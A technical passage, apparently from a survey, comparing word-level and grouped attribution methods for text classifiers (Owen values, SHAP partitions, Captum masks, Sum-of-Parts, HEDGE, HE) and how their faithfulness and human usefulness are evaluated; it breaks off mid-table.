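Published objections tend to target groups fixed in advance rather than grouping itself. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, argue that an image method shouldn't fix its regions beforehand because the relevant ones "are not known in advance". If the first division is poor, LIME can't correct it. Their method instead builds a tree of regions and divides them further where the scores are high. *Shapley Sets* (2023) also rejects groups fixed in advance. It derives them from the function being explained, putting inputs together when their effects can't be separated. For the invented classifier, that would give one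 group of three words with a score of 1. In a real network, it could put nearly the whole text in one group, as Archipelago can when no limit is set.

### The Owen value

The standard game-theoretic answer to the sceptics is to make the grouping an explicit part of the calculation. The Owen value, introduced in 1977, is for players who have already formed unions, such as parties in a parliament. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) describes two levels of bargaining, in which the unions first settle their shares with each other and each union then divides its share among its members.

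For word i in group k, the formula is

$$\omega_i = \sum_{R \subseteq M \setminus \{k\}}\ \sum_{T \subseteq B_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(b-|T|-1)!}{b!}\,\big[v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T)\big]$$

M is the set of all m groups, and B<sub>k</sub> is the word's own group, with b words. R is a set of other groups that are present, and Q<sub>R</sub> contains all their words. T is a set of words from the word's own group. The first fraction is the Shapley weight for groups, and the second is the weight for words within a group. Other groups are present or absent as a whole, so only the word's own group can be partly present.

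With "very good" as a group, "very" changes the output only when both "not" and "good" are present. Each fraction is then 1/2, so "very" scores 1/4. "Good" also scores 1/4, and "not" scores 1/2. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) gets the same result more simply by averaging over only the orders that keep each group together. Four of the six orders keep "very" and "good" together. "Not" comes last in two of them, and "very" and "good" in one each.

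The Owen value gives each word a score and each group a total, and the word scores add up to the output. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) points out that it equals the Shapley value if every word is its own group or all the words form one group. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses the Owen value to give a week of past measurements the same standing as each outside factor, then divides the week's score among the seven days.

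But the group totals still depend on the partition, and so do the word scores:

| Partition | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not / very / good | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| not / very good | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| not very / good | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| not good / very | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| not very good | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The comparison with a parliament is also imperfect, because party members have agreed to vote together, whereas a classifier accepts any combination of words. *Dimensions of Power* describes the Owen value as suited to cases where some coalitions would never form. Using it on text therefore needs a separate reason for each group, such as a measured interaction.

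### How SHAP groups text

Many people who use SHAP on text get Owen values without choosing any groups. Its Partition explainer works with a tree of nested groups, which SHAP builds automatically for each text. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Join neighbouring tokens into larger and larger pieces until one piece covers the text.
2. Start from the whole text and split it into its two halves. Score each half with the other half present and again with it absent, and average the two results.
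3. Keep splitting, starting with the pieces that have the largest effects, until the allowed number of classifier runs is used up.
4. Divide the score of any unsplit piece equally among its tokens.

Rashid and colleagues write the calculation as a formula that refers back to itself:

$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\,T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1 \text{ and } T_2 \\[4pt] \tfrac{1}{|T|}\,\big[v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)\big] & \text{if } T \text{ stays whole} \end{cases}$$

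T is the current piece, T<sub>1</sub> is the half that contains token i, and Q is the set of tokens from elsewhere that are present. According to SHAP's documentation, a balanced tree needs a number of runs that grows only with the square of the text's length. (Some people call these nested scores Winter values.)

Every split has two sides, so the tree must pair two of the three words in "not very good". If SHAP splits the phrase completely, it can't give each word 1/3. The tree's shape affects the words' shares more in longer phrases. If a classifier needs all eight words of a phrase, a balanced tree gives each word 1/8, while a tree that splits off one word at a time gives the first word 1/2 and the last two 1/128 each.

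The automatic trees only loosely follow grammar. A programmer's notes on SHAP's code, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, trace how SHAP grouped the words in "What a great movie! if you have no taste." It joined "have" to "no" before adding "taste", whereas a parser would put "no taste" together. "Great" and "movie" each scored 3.89, which suggests that SHAP never split the pair and gave each word half of its score. A reader would wrongly conclude that "movie" is as positive as "great" to the classifier.

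In long texts, the pieces can be very large. In one film review from SHAP's *text plot* page, the highest-scoring piece has 82 tokens and runs across two sentences. In another, one piece ends after "easily the most" and the next begins with "underrated film". The plot shows unsplit pieces as units, but a bar chart of average token scores hides them. People may therefore mistake the scores of groups they never chose for word scores.

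### Letting users define the groups

Users of Captum, an explanation library from Meta, choose which parts of the text to treat as one unit. They supply a feature mask, which gives each part a number, and Captum removes or replaces all parts with the same number together. The right unit "always depends on the actual application and the user's desire", according to its source code.

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, offer some advice on making that choice. Their example is a prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, FL, which a language model continues with a list of hobbies. They recommend three things:

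- Choose units that leave a natural text when they change. Replacing only "Palm" would probably produce a city that doesn't exist in Florida.
- Group parts that depend on each other, such as the city and the state, or "Dave" and "His".
- Replace a part with something that fits the context, such as another city, instead of a blank.

The same example shows how grouping can change a ranking. For the hobby "golfing", the separate scores were 1.08 for the city, 0.76 for "lawyer", 0.61 for the state, 0.47 for "Dave" and 0.22 for "His". "Lawyer" ranks second of five, well above "Dave". Adding the related parts together gives 1.69 for the place (city and state), 0.76 for "lawyer" and 0.69 for the person ("Dave" and "His"), so the job and the person are almost level. Masking each pair together in Captum could give different totals.

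The advice is sensible, but it addresses unnatural inputs, not the dependence on the partition. Captum also displays group scores differently from SHAP. Its *Feature Ablation* page explains that every member of a group receives the group's full score. With "very good" masked together, Captum's Shapley method would show 1/2 on all three words of "not very good", and a reader who added them up would get 1.5 for an output of 1. Printing the score once, above the phrase, would be clearer.

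### Reporting more than one grouping

One compromise is to show how much the scores vary across groupings. For a text of ten words, running the classifier on every combination of words takes 1,024 runs. The Owen values for all 115,975 partitions can then be calculated from those outputs without running the classifier again, and an explanation could give each word's lowest and highest score. In "not very good", all three words would range from 1/4 to 1/2, which correctly suggests that none matters more than the others. Longer texts need too many runs for this, but an explanation could still compare results for words, phrases and sentences, and note any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

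Another compromise is to keep the words separate but also report their interactions. The software library shapiq supports this, treating each word as a player. In Brom's example of word scores alone failing, a classifier labels a Portuguese request for notifications about calendar events. It chose its label with a probability of 0.9999, and removing any single word changed almost nothing, because several words supported the same answer.

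To test whether interactions reveal such duplication, Brom trained a classifier on texts with invented tokens, including two that were each enough for a particular label. A pairwise Shapley interaction index detected the duplicated evidence with an F1 of 0.90, and HEDGE, which builds groups, scored 0.89. So in this test, reporting interactions between separate units worked as well as grouping them. The test did not show that either method can detect evidence that works only in combination, such as "not very good".

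Pairs can also be misleading when three words act together. For the invented classifier, the best-fitting formula starts at 1/8, subtracts 1/4 for each word present and adds 1/2 for each pair. It predicts 0.875 for the full phrase, close to the correct 1, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the negative word scores that each word counts against the label. Showing the three words as one group with a score of 1 is simpler and more accurate.

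## Do groups describe the classifier more accurately?

Scores change with the grouping. To find out which grouping is best, researchers compare explanations for faithfulness, which is how accurately they describe what the classifier does. Some do this mathematically, using functions simple enough that it is easy to see how they work. Others remove words from real texts and measure how much the prediction changes.

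### What single scores cannot reproduce

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, make the clearest theoretical case for groups. They treat a set of scores as a set of predictions. If the scores are faithful, adding up those of the words that are present should give the classifier's output on just those words. For a selection of words S, the insertion error is the gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{InsErr}(S) = \Big|\, v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \Big|$$

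As before, v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. Group G<sub>i</sub> has score α<sub>i</sub>, which counts only if S contains every word in the group. Single-word scores are the case in which every group has one word. The total insertion error is the sum of the gaps over all possible selections S.

The smallest interesting case is a product of two features. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if "not" and "bad" are both present and 0 otherwise, and an explanation gives "not" the score a and "bad" the score b:

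| Words present | Output | Error with single scores | Error with one group scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | \|a\| | 0 |
| bad | 0 | \|b\| | 0 |
| not bad | 1 | \|1 − a − b\| | 0 |

The numbers a, b and 1 − a − b always add up to 1, so their absolute values add up to at least 1. The total error therefore cannot be less than 1 for any choice of single scores. The Shapley values are both 1/2 and give this minimum, while the leave-one-out scores are both 1 and give a total error of 3. With one group, the error is zero everywhere.

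You et al. prove a general version. If a function is a sum of m terms, each of which depends jointly on a different set of features, then m groups are enough for zero error. The same groups give zero deletion error, which compares the scores with the fall in output when words are removed. For scores given to individual features, they prove lower bounds on the deletion error of one long product and on the insertion error of two products that share some features. They calculate both bounds for up to 20 features and conjecture that the totals keep growing exponentially.

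That growth is less dramatic than it sounds, because the number of selections doubles with every added feature. For a product of 20 features, the paper's fitted curve gives a total deletion error of about 185,000. This averages 0.18 over roughly a million selections, compared with 0.25 for a product of two. The insertion error is an even weaker argument against single scores. For one product of any length, scoring every feature at zero keeps the total insertion error to at most 1. For the paper's sum of two products with 21 features, zero scores leave a total error of only 256 over two million selections. Nearly all those selections lack some necessary feature, so the output is 0, as zero scores predict.

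The theorem also permits groups to overlap, which most of the methods described so far do not. The table gives the smallest possible total insertion error for three invented classifiers:

| The classifier outputs | Single words | All words in one group | Groups that give zero error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if "not" and "bad" are both present | 1 | 0 | not + bad |
| 1 if "superb" or "wonderful" or both are present | 1 | 2 | superb; wonderful; superb + wonderful |
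| 1 for "not" with "good", and another 1 for "not" with "funny" | 2 | 2 | not + good; not + funny |

In the second row, putting the synonyms in one group increases the error. The group's score shows their joint effect, but not that either word alone would have been enough. A perfect description needs scores of +1 for each word and −1 for the pair. In the third row, "not" has to belong to two groups, and none of the five possible partitions does better than single words. The theorem therefore supports using partitions only when words must appear together to have their effect and each word belongs to just one such combination.

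It also sets no useful limit on the number of groups. Any function of the presence or absence of 20 words can be written as a sum of products, but the sum may have more than a million terms. Experiments are needed to tell whether a few groups can describe a real classifier.

### The Sum-of-Parts classifier

You and colleagues used the theorem to design a classifier that works through groups from the start. Like InterpretCC, it adds up the outputs for separate parts of the text, but it learns the groups from labelled examples instead of taking them from a library catalogue:

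1. A group generator reads the whole text and forms up to 20 groups. For each group, it scores every token and keeps the top 20%.
2. A frozen predictor, which is an existing classifier that stays unchanged during training, runs on each group with all the other tokens masked.
3. A sparse selector gives each group a weight between 0 and 1. It sets many of the weights to exactly 0, so that the reader has fewer groups to inspect.
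4. The final output is the weighted sum:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i \, h(g_i \odot x)$$

Here g<sub>i</sub> ⊙ x is the text with only group i visible, h is the frozen predictor and c<sub>i</sub> is the group's weight. If two groups have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the predictor gives them logits of 2 and −1, they contribute +1.4 and −0.3, and the output is their sum, 1.1.

The only test on text used MultiRC, a collection of passages with questions and proposed answers, where the classifier has to decide whether an answer is correct. For comparison, You and colleagues turned existing explanation methods into classifiers by giving the frozen BERT only each method's highest-scoring fifth of the tokens. They also tested FRESH, a 2020 method that selects tokens by their attention scores in one transformer, then trains a second transformer to classify the text from those tokens alone. Their version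 did not train the second transformer and gave the tokens to the frozen BERT instead, which may have put FRESH at a disadvantage.

The last column of the table measures overlap with the evidence that people had marked in the passages. It divides the number of tokens in both selections by the number in either:

| Classifier | Error rate | Overlap with marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on the full text | 0.318 | – |
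| Sum-of-Parts | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| RISE, converted | 0.366 | 0.150 |
| FRESH, modified | 0.386 | 0.176 |
| LIME, converted | 0.475 | 0.177 |
| Archipelago, converted | 0.515 | 0.098 |

RISE, which tied with Sum-of-Parts, used one group and scored tokens individually by their effect across many randomly masked copies of the text. Sum-of-Parts' lead over FRESH is also smaller than the margins of error (0.021 for Sum-of-Parts and 0.039 for FRESH). Archipelago, the other method in the comparison that searches for interacting groups, did no better than guessing.

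One reason for the tie may be that the 20 groups were very similar. The generator used a single attention head (one of the parallel scoring units in a transformer) for MultiRC, and You and colleagues note that groups from the same head tend to be similar. Sum-of-Parts did much better on photographs, with an error rate of 0.267 compared with 0.537 for FRESH. The error rate on photographs was also 6 points lower with five groups than with two.

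The learned groups do not have the best overlap either, and overlap is low for every method. If people had marked a fifth of each passage, a random fifth would overlap with it by 0.11 on average. LIME has the highest overlap by a small margin but nearly the worst error rate, so choosing the tokens that people consider relevant did not help BERT to answer.

You and colleagues call the explanation faithful by construction because the contributions add up exactly to the output. But it is faithful to the new classifier, which is a different system from the original BERT and makes more mistakes. The explanation also doesn't show how BERT combined the tokens within a group, and in a 300-token passage each group has 60.

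The generator sees the whole text, so it could also work out the answer itself and signal it through its choice of tokens. You et al. checked for this on photographs by training another network to guess the label from the groups' positions alone. That network was right 0.1% of the time, as expected from random guessing among 1,000 labels. They did not run this check on MultiRC.

### Scoring an explanation by removing words

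Sum-of-Parts sidesteps the harder problem of explaining a classifier that already exists. For that, most studies use deletion tests, which remove the highest-scored words and measure how far the prediction falls. The usual measure has the awkward name of area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,p(\hat{y} \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_i^{(k)})\Big]$$

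N is the number of texts, ŷ is the label the classifier originally predicted for each text, and x̃<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> is text i without the k% of its words that scored highest. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the text contributes 0.55. Higher values are better.

Chen and colleagues, who developed HEDGE, also report what they call log-odds:

$$\text{Log-odds}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_i^{(k)})}{p(\hat{y} \mid x_i)}$$

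The log-odds score here is the logarithm of the probability after words are removed divided by the probability before, which differs from the log-odds used elsewhere in this subject. Padding replaces the removed words, and lower scores are better. A fall from 0.95 to 0.40 gives −0.87, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.01 gives −4.55, so a few texts whose probability falls close to zero can dominate the average.

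Neither measure requires an explanation to contain groups, so Chen and colleagues added a cohesion score. To compute it, they take the highest-scored span out of the text, put its words back one at a time in random places, and record the fall in probability, averaged over 100 shuffles. If "waste of good" matters as a phrase, scattering its words should weaken the prediction even though all three are still there.

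### HEDGE and the bottom of the tree

With a fifth of the words removed, HEDGE did best on both measures for all three classifiers and both collections of film reviews. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | AOPC, Treebank | Log-odds, Treebank | AOPC, IMDB | Log-odds, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.479 | −0.862 | 0.411 | −1.126 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | −0.723 | 0.335 | −0.849 |
| Shapley values from sampling | 0.462 | −0.836 | 0.355 | −1.037 |
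| LIME | 0.134 | −0.186 | 0.060 | −0.133 |

On the Treebank, the lead over leave-one-out is only 0.015, and leave-one-out did better when the test removed fewer words. Chen and colleagues suspect that leave-one-out picks words in a way that matches the test. This must be true when a single word is deleted, since leave-one-out ranks words by exactly the drop that the test measures.

These results support HEDGE's way of scoring single words, but they are almost no evidence about its groups. To compare HEDGE with methods that score words, Chen and colleagues ranked the single words at the bottom of its tree. HEDGE scores each of these words by running the classifier on that word alone, so the score is the same wherever the algorithm cuts the text. Its AOPC would still have been 0.479 if it had made every cut at random.

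Only the cohesion score tests the spans. For an LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on the Treebank and 0.050 on IMDB, against 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD, which builds phrases up from words. For BERT, HEDGE scored 0.124 and 0.103. Chen and colleagues infer that BERT makes more use of context than the LSTM. This is plausible, but a fair comparison would also scatter randomly chosen spans of the same length, because scattering a long span disrupts a sentence more than scattering a short one, and both methods can return very long spans.

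### HE, LIME and the choice of filler

Ju and colleagues used the groups in the deletion test. They divided each group's score equally among its words, then removed words from the highest-scoring groups first. Once they had chosen a group, they ignored any larger groups that contained it. They removed the same number of words for every method.

For example, the synonyms "superb" and "wonderful" might add 2 to the log-odds whether one or both are present, while "nice" adds another 0.5. Leave-one-out ranks "nice" first, because removing either synonym alone changes nothing. Removing the top two words in this ranking takes away "nice" and one synonym, which lowers the log-odds by 0.5. If a method scores the synonyms together, its top two words are the synonyms, and removing them lowers the log-odds by 2.

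The study covered BERT on the Treebank and on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second. Ju and colleagues removed 10% or 20% of the words, either by deleting them or by replacing them with padding. Averaging their AOPC results over both collections and both amounts gives the following, in percentage points:

| Method | Padding | Deletion | Overall |
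|---|---|---|---|
| HE | 64.2 | 61.3 | 62.8 |
| LIME | 54.5 | 57.9 | 56.2 |
| HEDGE | 55.0 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 52.1 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| ACD | 48.0 | 47.7 | 47.9 |

HE, which merges the groups that interact most strongly, did best in seven of the eight comparisons. LIME did slightly better in the eighth, on MNLI with a fifth of the words deleted. Among the older methods, scoring groups did not generally help, since LIME beat both HEDGE and ACD overall.

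HE may have done better only because it has more groups to choose from. Ju and colleagues tested this with a version that merges groups at random. The random version was slightly better than single words at some settings on the Treebank and no better on MNLI, while the versions that merged by interaction were clearly better on both. This is the best evidence from deletion tests that the choice of groups matters. But the test is partly circular, as it was for T-EBAnO, because HE with leave-one-out also scores its groups by removing them. A method that only searched for the most damaging words to remove would also do well, even if it explained nothing else about the classifier.

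The two studies report very different scores for LIME. With BERT on the Treebank and a fifth of the words deleted, LIME's AOPC was 0.134 in the HEDGE study and 0.497 in this one. HEDGE's AOPC differed much less, at 0.479 and 0.441. The gap between the two LIME scores is more than twenty times HEDGE's lead over leave-one-out. Differences in how each team set up LIME probably explain most of it.

The order changed again in a later rerun by a different team, Chen and colleagues, who developed PE. They tested HEDGE and both versions of HE on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they need. On the film reviews, HE with leave-one-out scored below HEDGE, with an average AOPC of 0.090 against 0.111 for deletion. On the questions, it scored above HEDGE for deletion and below it for padding. PE scored 0.328 on the film reviews, far above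 the others, but it again ranked single words. Each word's score was its leave-one-out effect, adjusted for its position in PE's two learned spaces, so the tree of groups did not affect the result.

### What deletion tests reward

In Ju and colleagues' results, HEDGE does slightly better than LIME when the test replaces words with padding and clearly worse when the test deletes them. HEDGE uses padding to calculate its scores, and LIME normally deletes words, so each does better when the test removes words the same way it does. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that, for classifiers in general, the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed features. A difference of a few points between two methods may therefore arise only because one of them removes words the same way the test does.

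The altered texts are unnatural inputs whatever filler is used. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that this allows the tests to be gamed. They examined comprehensiveness, which is the fall in the prediction when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency, which measures how well the prediction holds up on those words alone. They raised both scores dramatically without changing the classifier's predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. This is possible because fragments of a text look different from whole texts and from each other, so a classifier can treat them differently. For instance, it could become unsure whenever the highlighted words are missing.

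Hsia and colleagues also got around EVAL-X, a set of measures designed to prevent such exploits, with explanations that encode the label. For example, explanations might highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. Anyone who knew the code could recover the label, even if the highlighted words had not influenced it. A learned group generator could encode labels in the same way, so the missing leak check on MultiRC matters.

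Deletion tests also favour classifiers that rely on few words. Suppose one classifier calls a review positive because of "superb" alone, and another gives equal weight to "superb", "moving" and "funny". Removing "superb" takes away all the support for the first prediction but only a third of the support for the second, even if both explanations are right. This bias matters little when every method explains the same classifier, as in the HEDGE and HE studies, but Sum-of-Parts and the methods compared with it are different classifiers. On MultiRC, Sum-of-Parts had the best result of twelve methods when You and colleagues gradually enlarged the groups and the worst when they gradually shrank them. They attribute the poor result to groups that compensate for each other. That may be right, but a method that ranks its tokens badly would also do poorly when the groups shrink, so we can't tell from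 this test which is the cause.

### Keeping the number of words equal

Newer "soft" tests use scores as probabilities instead of dividing words sharply into removed and kept. One test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a word scored 0.8 stays in about four out of five random copies of the text. A companion test removes words with the same probabilities. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that these tests favor methods simply for giving higher scores. A method with a higher average score keeps more words, and the prediction stays the same because more of the text remains.

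They demonstrated the problem with film reviews and the language model Llama. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient-based methods kept about 20. The random scores ranked second of eight methods at preserving the prediction.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the average matches a fixed target. For example, squaring the scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0 lowers their average from 0.40 to 0.27 without changing their order. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. The test covers targets from 5% to 95%.

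Even after this correction, the methods were not much better than random scores. Huang and Chan tested two language models on five collections of text. For keeping words, the best average result was 0.505 with one model and 0.467 with the other, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. For removing words, random scores beat at least two of the eight real methods with each model.

The methods had an advantage only at targets above one half. In the removal test on the Treebank, this meant removing about 60% of the text or more, far more than the 10% or 20% removed in the HEDGE and HE studies. Huang and Chan do not know whether the models need more context to do the task at all or whether the methods rank the wrong words highest.

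All the methods in that study scored single tokens. The test could cover groups if it kept or dropped all the words in a group together and kept the same expected number of words for every method. A method that groups "not bad" would then no longer lose credit whenever the random draw keeps "bad" and drops "not".

### Predicting the output on many versions of a text

A test can measure how well an explanation predicts the classifier's output on many randomly masked copies of a text, instead of removing only the top words. This is close to the insertion error in the theory, and it checks the whole explanation, including how the words combine. Brom's fits were a test of this kind, and in them single units and pairs explained most of the variation.

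*SPEX* (2025) explains language models on long inputs by searching for a small number of influential interactions without trying every combination. It uses a technique that recovers a signal from few measurements when most of the signal's components are near zero. On short inputs, it was about as faithful as the best methods that try every combination. Those methods become too slow on long inputs, where SPEX was significantly more faithful than single-feature scores on all three datasets.

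*ProxySPEX* (2025) helps to explain the gap. It finds that the faithfulness of single-feature scores plateaus, as one would expect if these scores miss interactions between features. It also finds that larger interactions tend to come with smaller ones among the same features. If three words matter jointly, some pairs of them usually matter too, so a method can build large groups from smaller ones, as HE does.

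This supports groups better than the deletion results do. It also partly answers the worry about a million terms, because a few interactions seem to drive much of a language model's output. However, the masked copies are still unnatural texts. The interactions can also overlap, so the result does not favour partitions. The units can be much larger than words. In one input of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three sentences people had marked as relevant.

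## Do people understand a classifier better from groups?

An explanation can describe a classifier accurately and still confuse its readers. Studies with human participants measure three things. In some, participants try to predict the classifier's output, a measure known as simulatability. In others, they do a task, such as labelling texts or choosing the better of two classifiers, and researchers check whether the explanation improves the results. In the rest, participants say how useful or trustworthy they find the explanation.

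These measures can give conflicting results. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024), people guessed a classifier's predictions at least 12.9% more accurately with explanations than from the text alone, but they were most confident without explanations.

Agreement with a person's own reading of the text is a separate measure. In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024), the correlation between the classifier's scores and one annotator's was 0.31 for words and 0.66 for phrases. The higher correlation makes phrases look more sensible, but they aren't necessarily more faithful to the classifier.

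### How people read word scores

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether people read a heatmap correctly. They showed 100 crowd workers sentences from Wikipedia, with each word coloured by its importance to a fact-checking classifier. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the classifier, from 1 to 7.

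The ratings depended partly on the colours of the neighbouring words. In one experiment with random colours, a word's rating tended to move towards the importance of the word on its left if both belonged to the same phrase, as "New" and "York" do. Unrelated neighbours pushed the rating the other way. With real SHAP scores, neighbours again affected the ratings, but within phrases the influence came from the word on the right and could go in either direction.

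People therefore already blend the scores of words that belong together, which is a reason to give "New York" a single score. But the workers saw only word scores, so the study does not show that they would read phrase scores more accurately.

### Guessing the output from words or spans

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, compared single words directly with spans of two to four words. They explained a convolutional network, which looks for short word patterns, on Amazon reviews and on scientific abstracts from three fields. Participants saw the three highest-scoring words or spans, but not the text, and guessed its class. A guess counted as correct if it matched the network's label, even when that label was wrong. The network had misclassified half of the texts. A confident correct guess scored 1, a confident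 wrong one −1, and unconfident guesses half as much:

| Method | Unit | Amazon reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | words | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | spans | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Decision trees | spans | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| LRP | spans | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| LRP | words | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | spans | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| DeepLIFT | words | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Random choice | spans | 0.12 | 0.29 |
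| Random choice | words | 0.06 | 0.07 |

LIME, which scores single words, did best, but its lead over the two best span methods was significant only on the abstracts. How a method calculates its scores seems to matter more here than the size of the units it scores.

LRP and DeepLIFT allow a cleaner comparison. Both trace the output back through the network's layers to the words, and their span scores are sums of word scores. Both did better with spans, but three spans contain 6 to 12 words, so participants also saw more of the text. The extra words alone could explain the improvement. On the abstracts, switching from words to spans raised the score of random choices by 0.22, more than it did for LRP (0.18) or DeepLIFT (0.12).

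### HEDGE's crowd workers

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test of HEDGE, which cuts a text where its words interact least. They asked nine crowd workers to guess a classifier's predictions for 100 film reviews. The workers saw each review with the top-scoring words or phrases from each method, and answered "positive" or "negative", or "N/A" if they could not tell. Chen and colleagues limited the phrases to five words to keep them readable.

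The workers guessed the LSTM's output correctly 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD, which also returns phrases. HEDGE's lead over LIME is four correct guesses per 100 reviews, which could easily be chance. ACD's result shows that phrases are not always easier to interpret than words.

A more serious flaw in the test is that a phrase such as "waste of good" reveals that a review is negative whether or not the reader understands the classifier. The LSTM's accuracy was 87%, so a worker who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would have matched its predictions 87% of the time, barely below HEDGE's result.

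For BERT, the match with HEDGE's phrases fell to 0.75, although BERT classified 97% of the reviews correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that more accurate models may be harder to interpret. The five-word limit may also have contributed, because it excludes any longer spans that BERT relies on.

### Concepts, and language models as readers

In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants also guessed a classifier's output, this time from concepts that a new method discovered automatically. They were right 98% of the time on beer reviews and 87% on news, compared with 83% and 78% when they saw concepts from an older method. They also did significantly better with the new method than with no explanation. These comparisons don't show whether concepts help more than word scores, and the codebook study doesn't show this for its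 word clouds either.

Human tests are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as readers. *ConSim* (2025) does this for concept explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, do it for words and sentences, though they study question answering instead of classification:

1. A small language model answers a question about a Wikipedia passage.
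2. An attribution method picks out the sentence or word that most influenced the answer.
3. GPT-5-mini sees the passage, the question and the answer. It predicts how the small model will answer a second question about the same passage, once with the explanation and once without it.

The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

| Model explained | Top sentence | Top word | Both |
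|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +16.9 | −0.3 | +8.9 |
| Mistral 7B | +9.9 | −1.1 | +8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.7 | +0.6 | +8.8 |

Hong and Roth conclude that isolated words lack context. This account is incomplete, because GPT-5-mini was given the whole passage. It also cannot explain why adding the top word to the top sentence made the explanation less helpful.

Another result suggests that predicting a model's answers does not always require understanding the model. The small models' written reasoning helped GPT-5-mini predict their answers more than any attribution did. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

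*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) similarly warns that language models acting as readers can bypass the explanations. The sentence results are therefore a reason to run the same test with people but cannot replace it.

### The stability of word and sentence scores

If an explanation changes while the classifier behaves the same, readers may reasonably stop trusting it. Earlier research had found this problem with token scores. Two networks with the same design and the same predictions could have very different lists of important words. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, examined whether sentences are more stable:

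1. Train the same network twice on the same data, changing only its random starting weights.
2. Explain the same texts for both copies with SHAP, scoring tokens in one version and whole sentences in the other.
3. Measure how far the top quarter of units in one copy's explanation overlaps with the top quarter in the other's.
4. Repeat the comparison between a trained copy and one whose final layers have random weights. Here a low overlap is better, because a classifier that has learned nothing should not get the same explanation.

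They applied these tests to four networks, including BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. For BERT on film reviews, the two trained copies had the same top sentences in 53% of cases, but never the same top tokens. The trained and random copies shared no top sentences in 49% of cases and no top tokens in 8%.

Sentences look better in these percentages than they are. The reviews averaged 232 words and 10 sentences, so the top quarter contained about 58 words but only two or three sentences. Two random selections of two sentences out of ten share none 62% of the time, while two random selections of 58 words out of 232 almost always overlap.

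The results for longer texts support the same conclusion. Sentences were more stable than tokens between trained copies of all four networks on the reviews and the abstracts, but tokens were more stable for all four on the Wikipedia articles, which averaged 117 sentences. Having few units to choose from may account for much of the advantage. The first test also assumes that networks with the same predictions make them for the same reasons. If they don't, a good explanation should differ between the copies.

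Zafar and colleagues also explained the same text ten times with the same network. SHAP estimates its scores from a random sample of word combinations, so the results vary. The overlap between runs was 12 to 67 points higher for sentences than for words. A sample of about 2,000 can cover most combinations of ten sentences, but almost none of the combinations of 232 words.

The advantage came from removing whole sentences during the calculation. When the researchers instead added up the token scores within each sentence, the sentence scores were less stable than the token scores in 8 of the 12 combinations of network and text collection. Software that scores tokens and then colours whole sentences would therefore lose most of the benefit.

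### Labelling texts with highlights

The same study tested both kinds of explanation on people. Crowd workers labelled film reviews as positive or negative, or decided whether Wikipedia articles had a promotional tone. Each worker saw 50 texts with either no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences, based on SHAP scores for BERT. The highlights covered at most 10% of each text, and the researchers shortened sentences that exceeded this limit. There were between 12 and 15 workers in each condition:

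| Texts | Highlights | Correct labels | Minutes for 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
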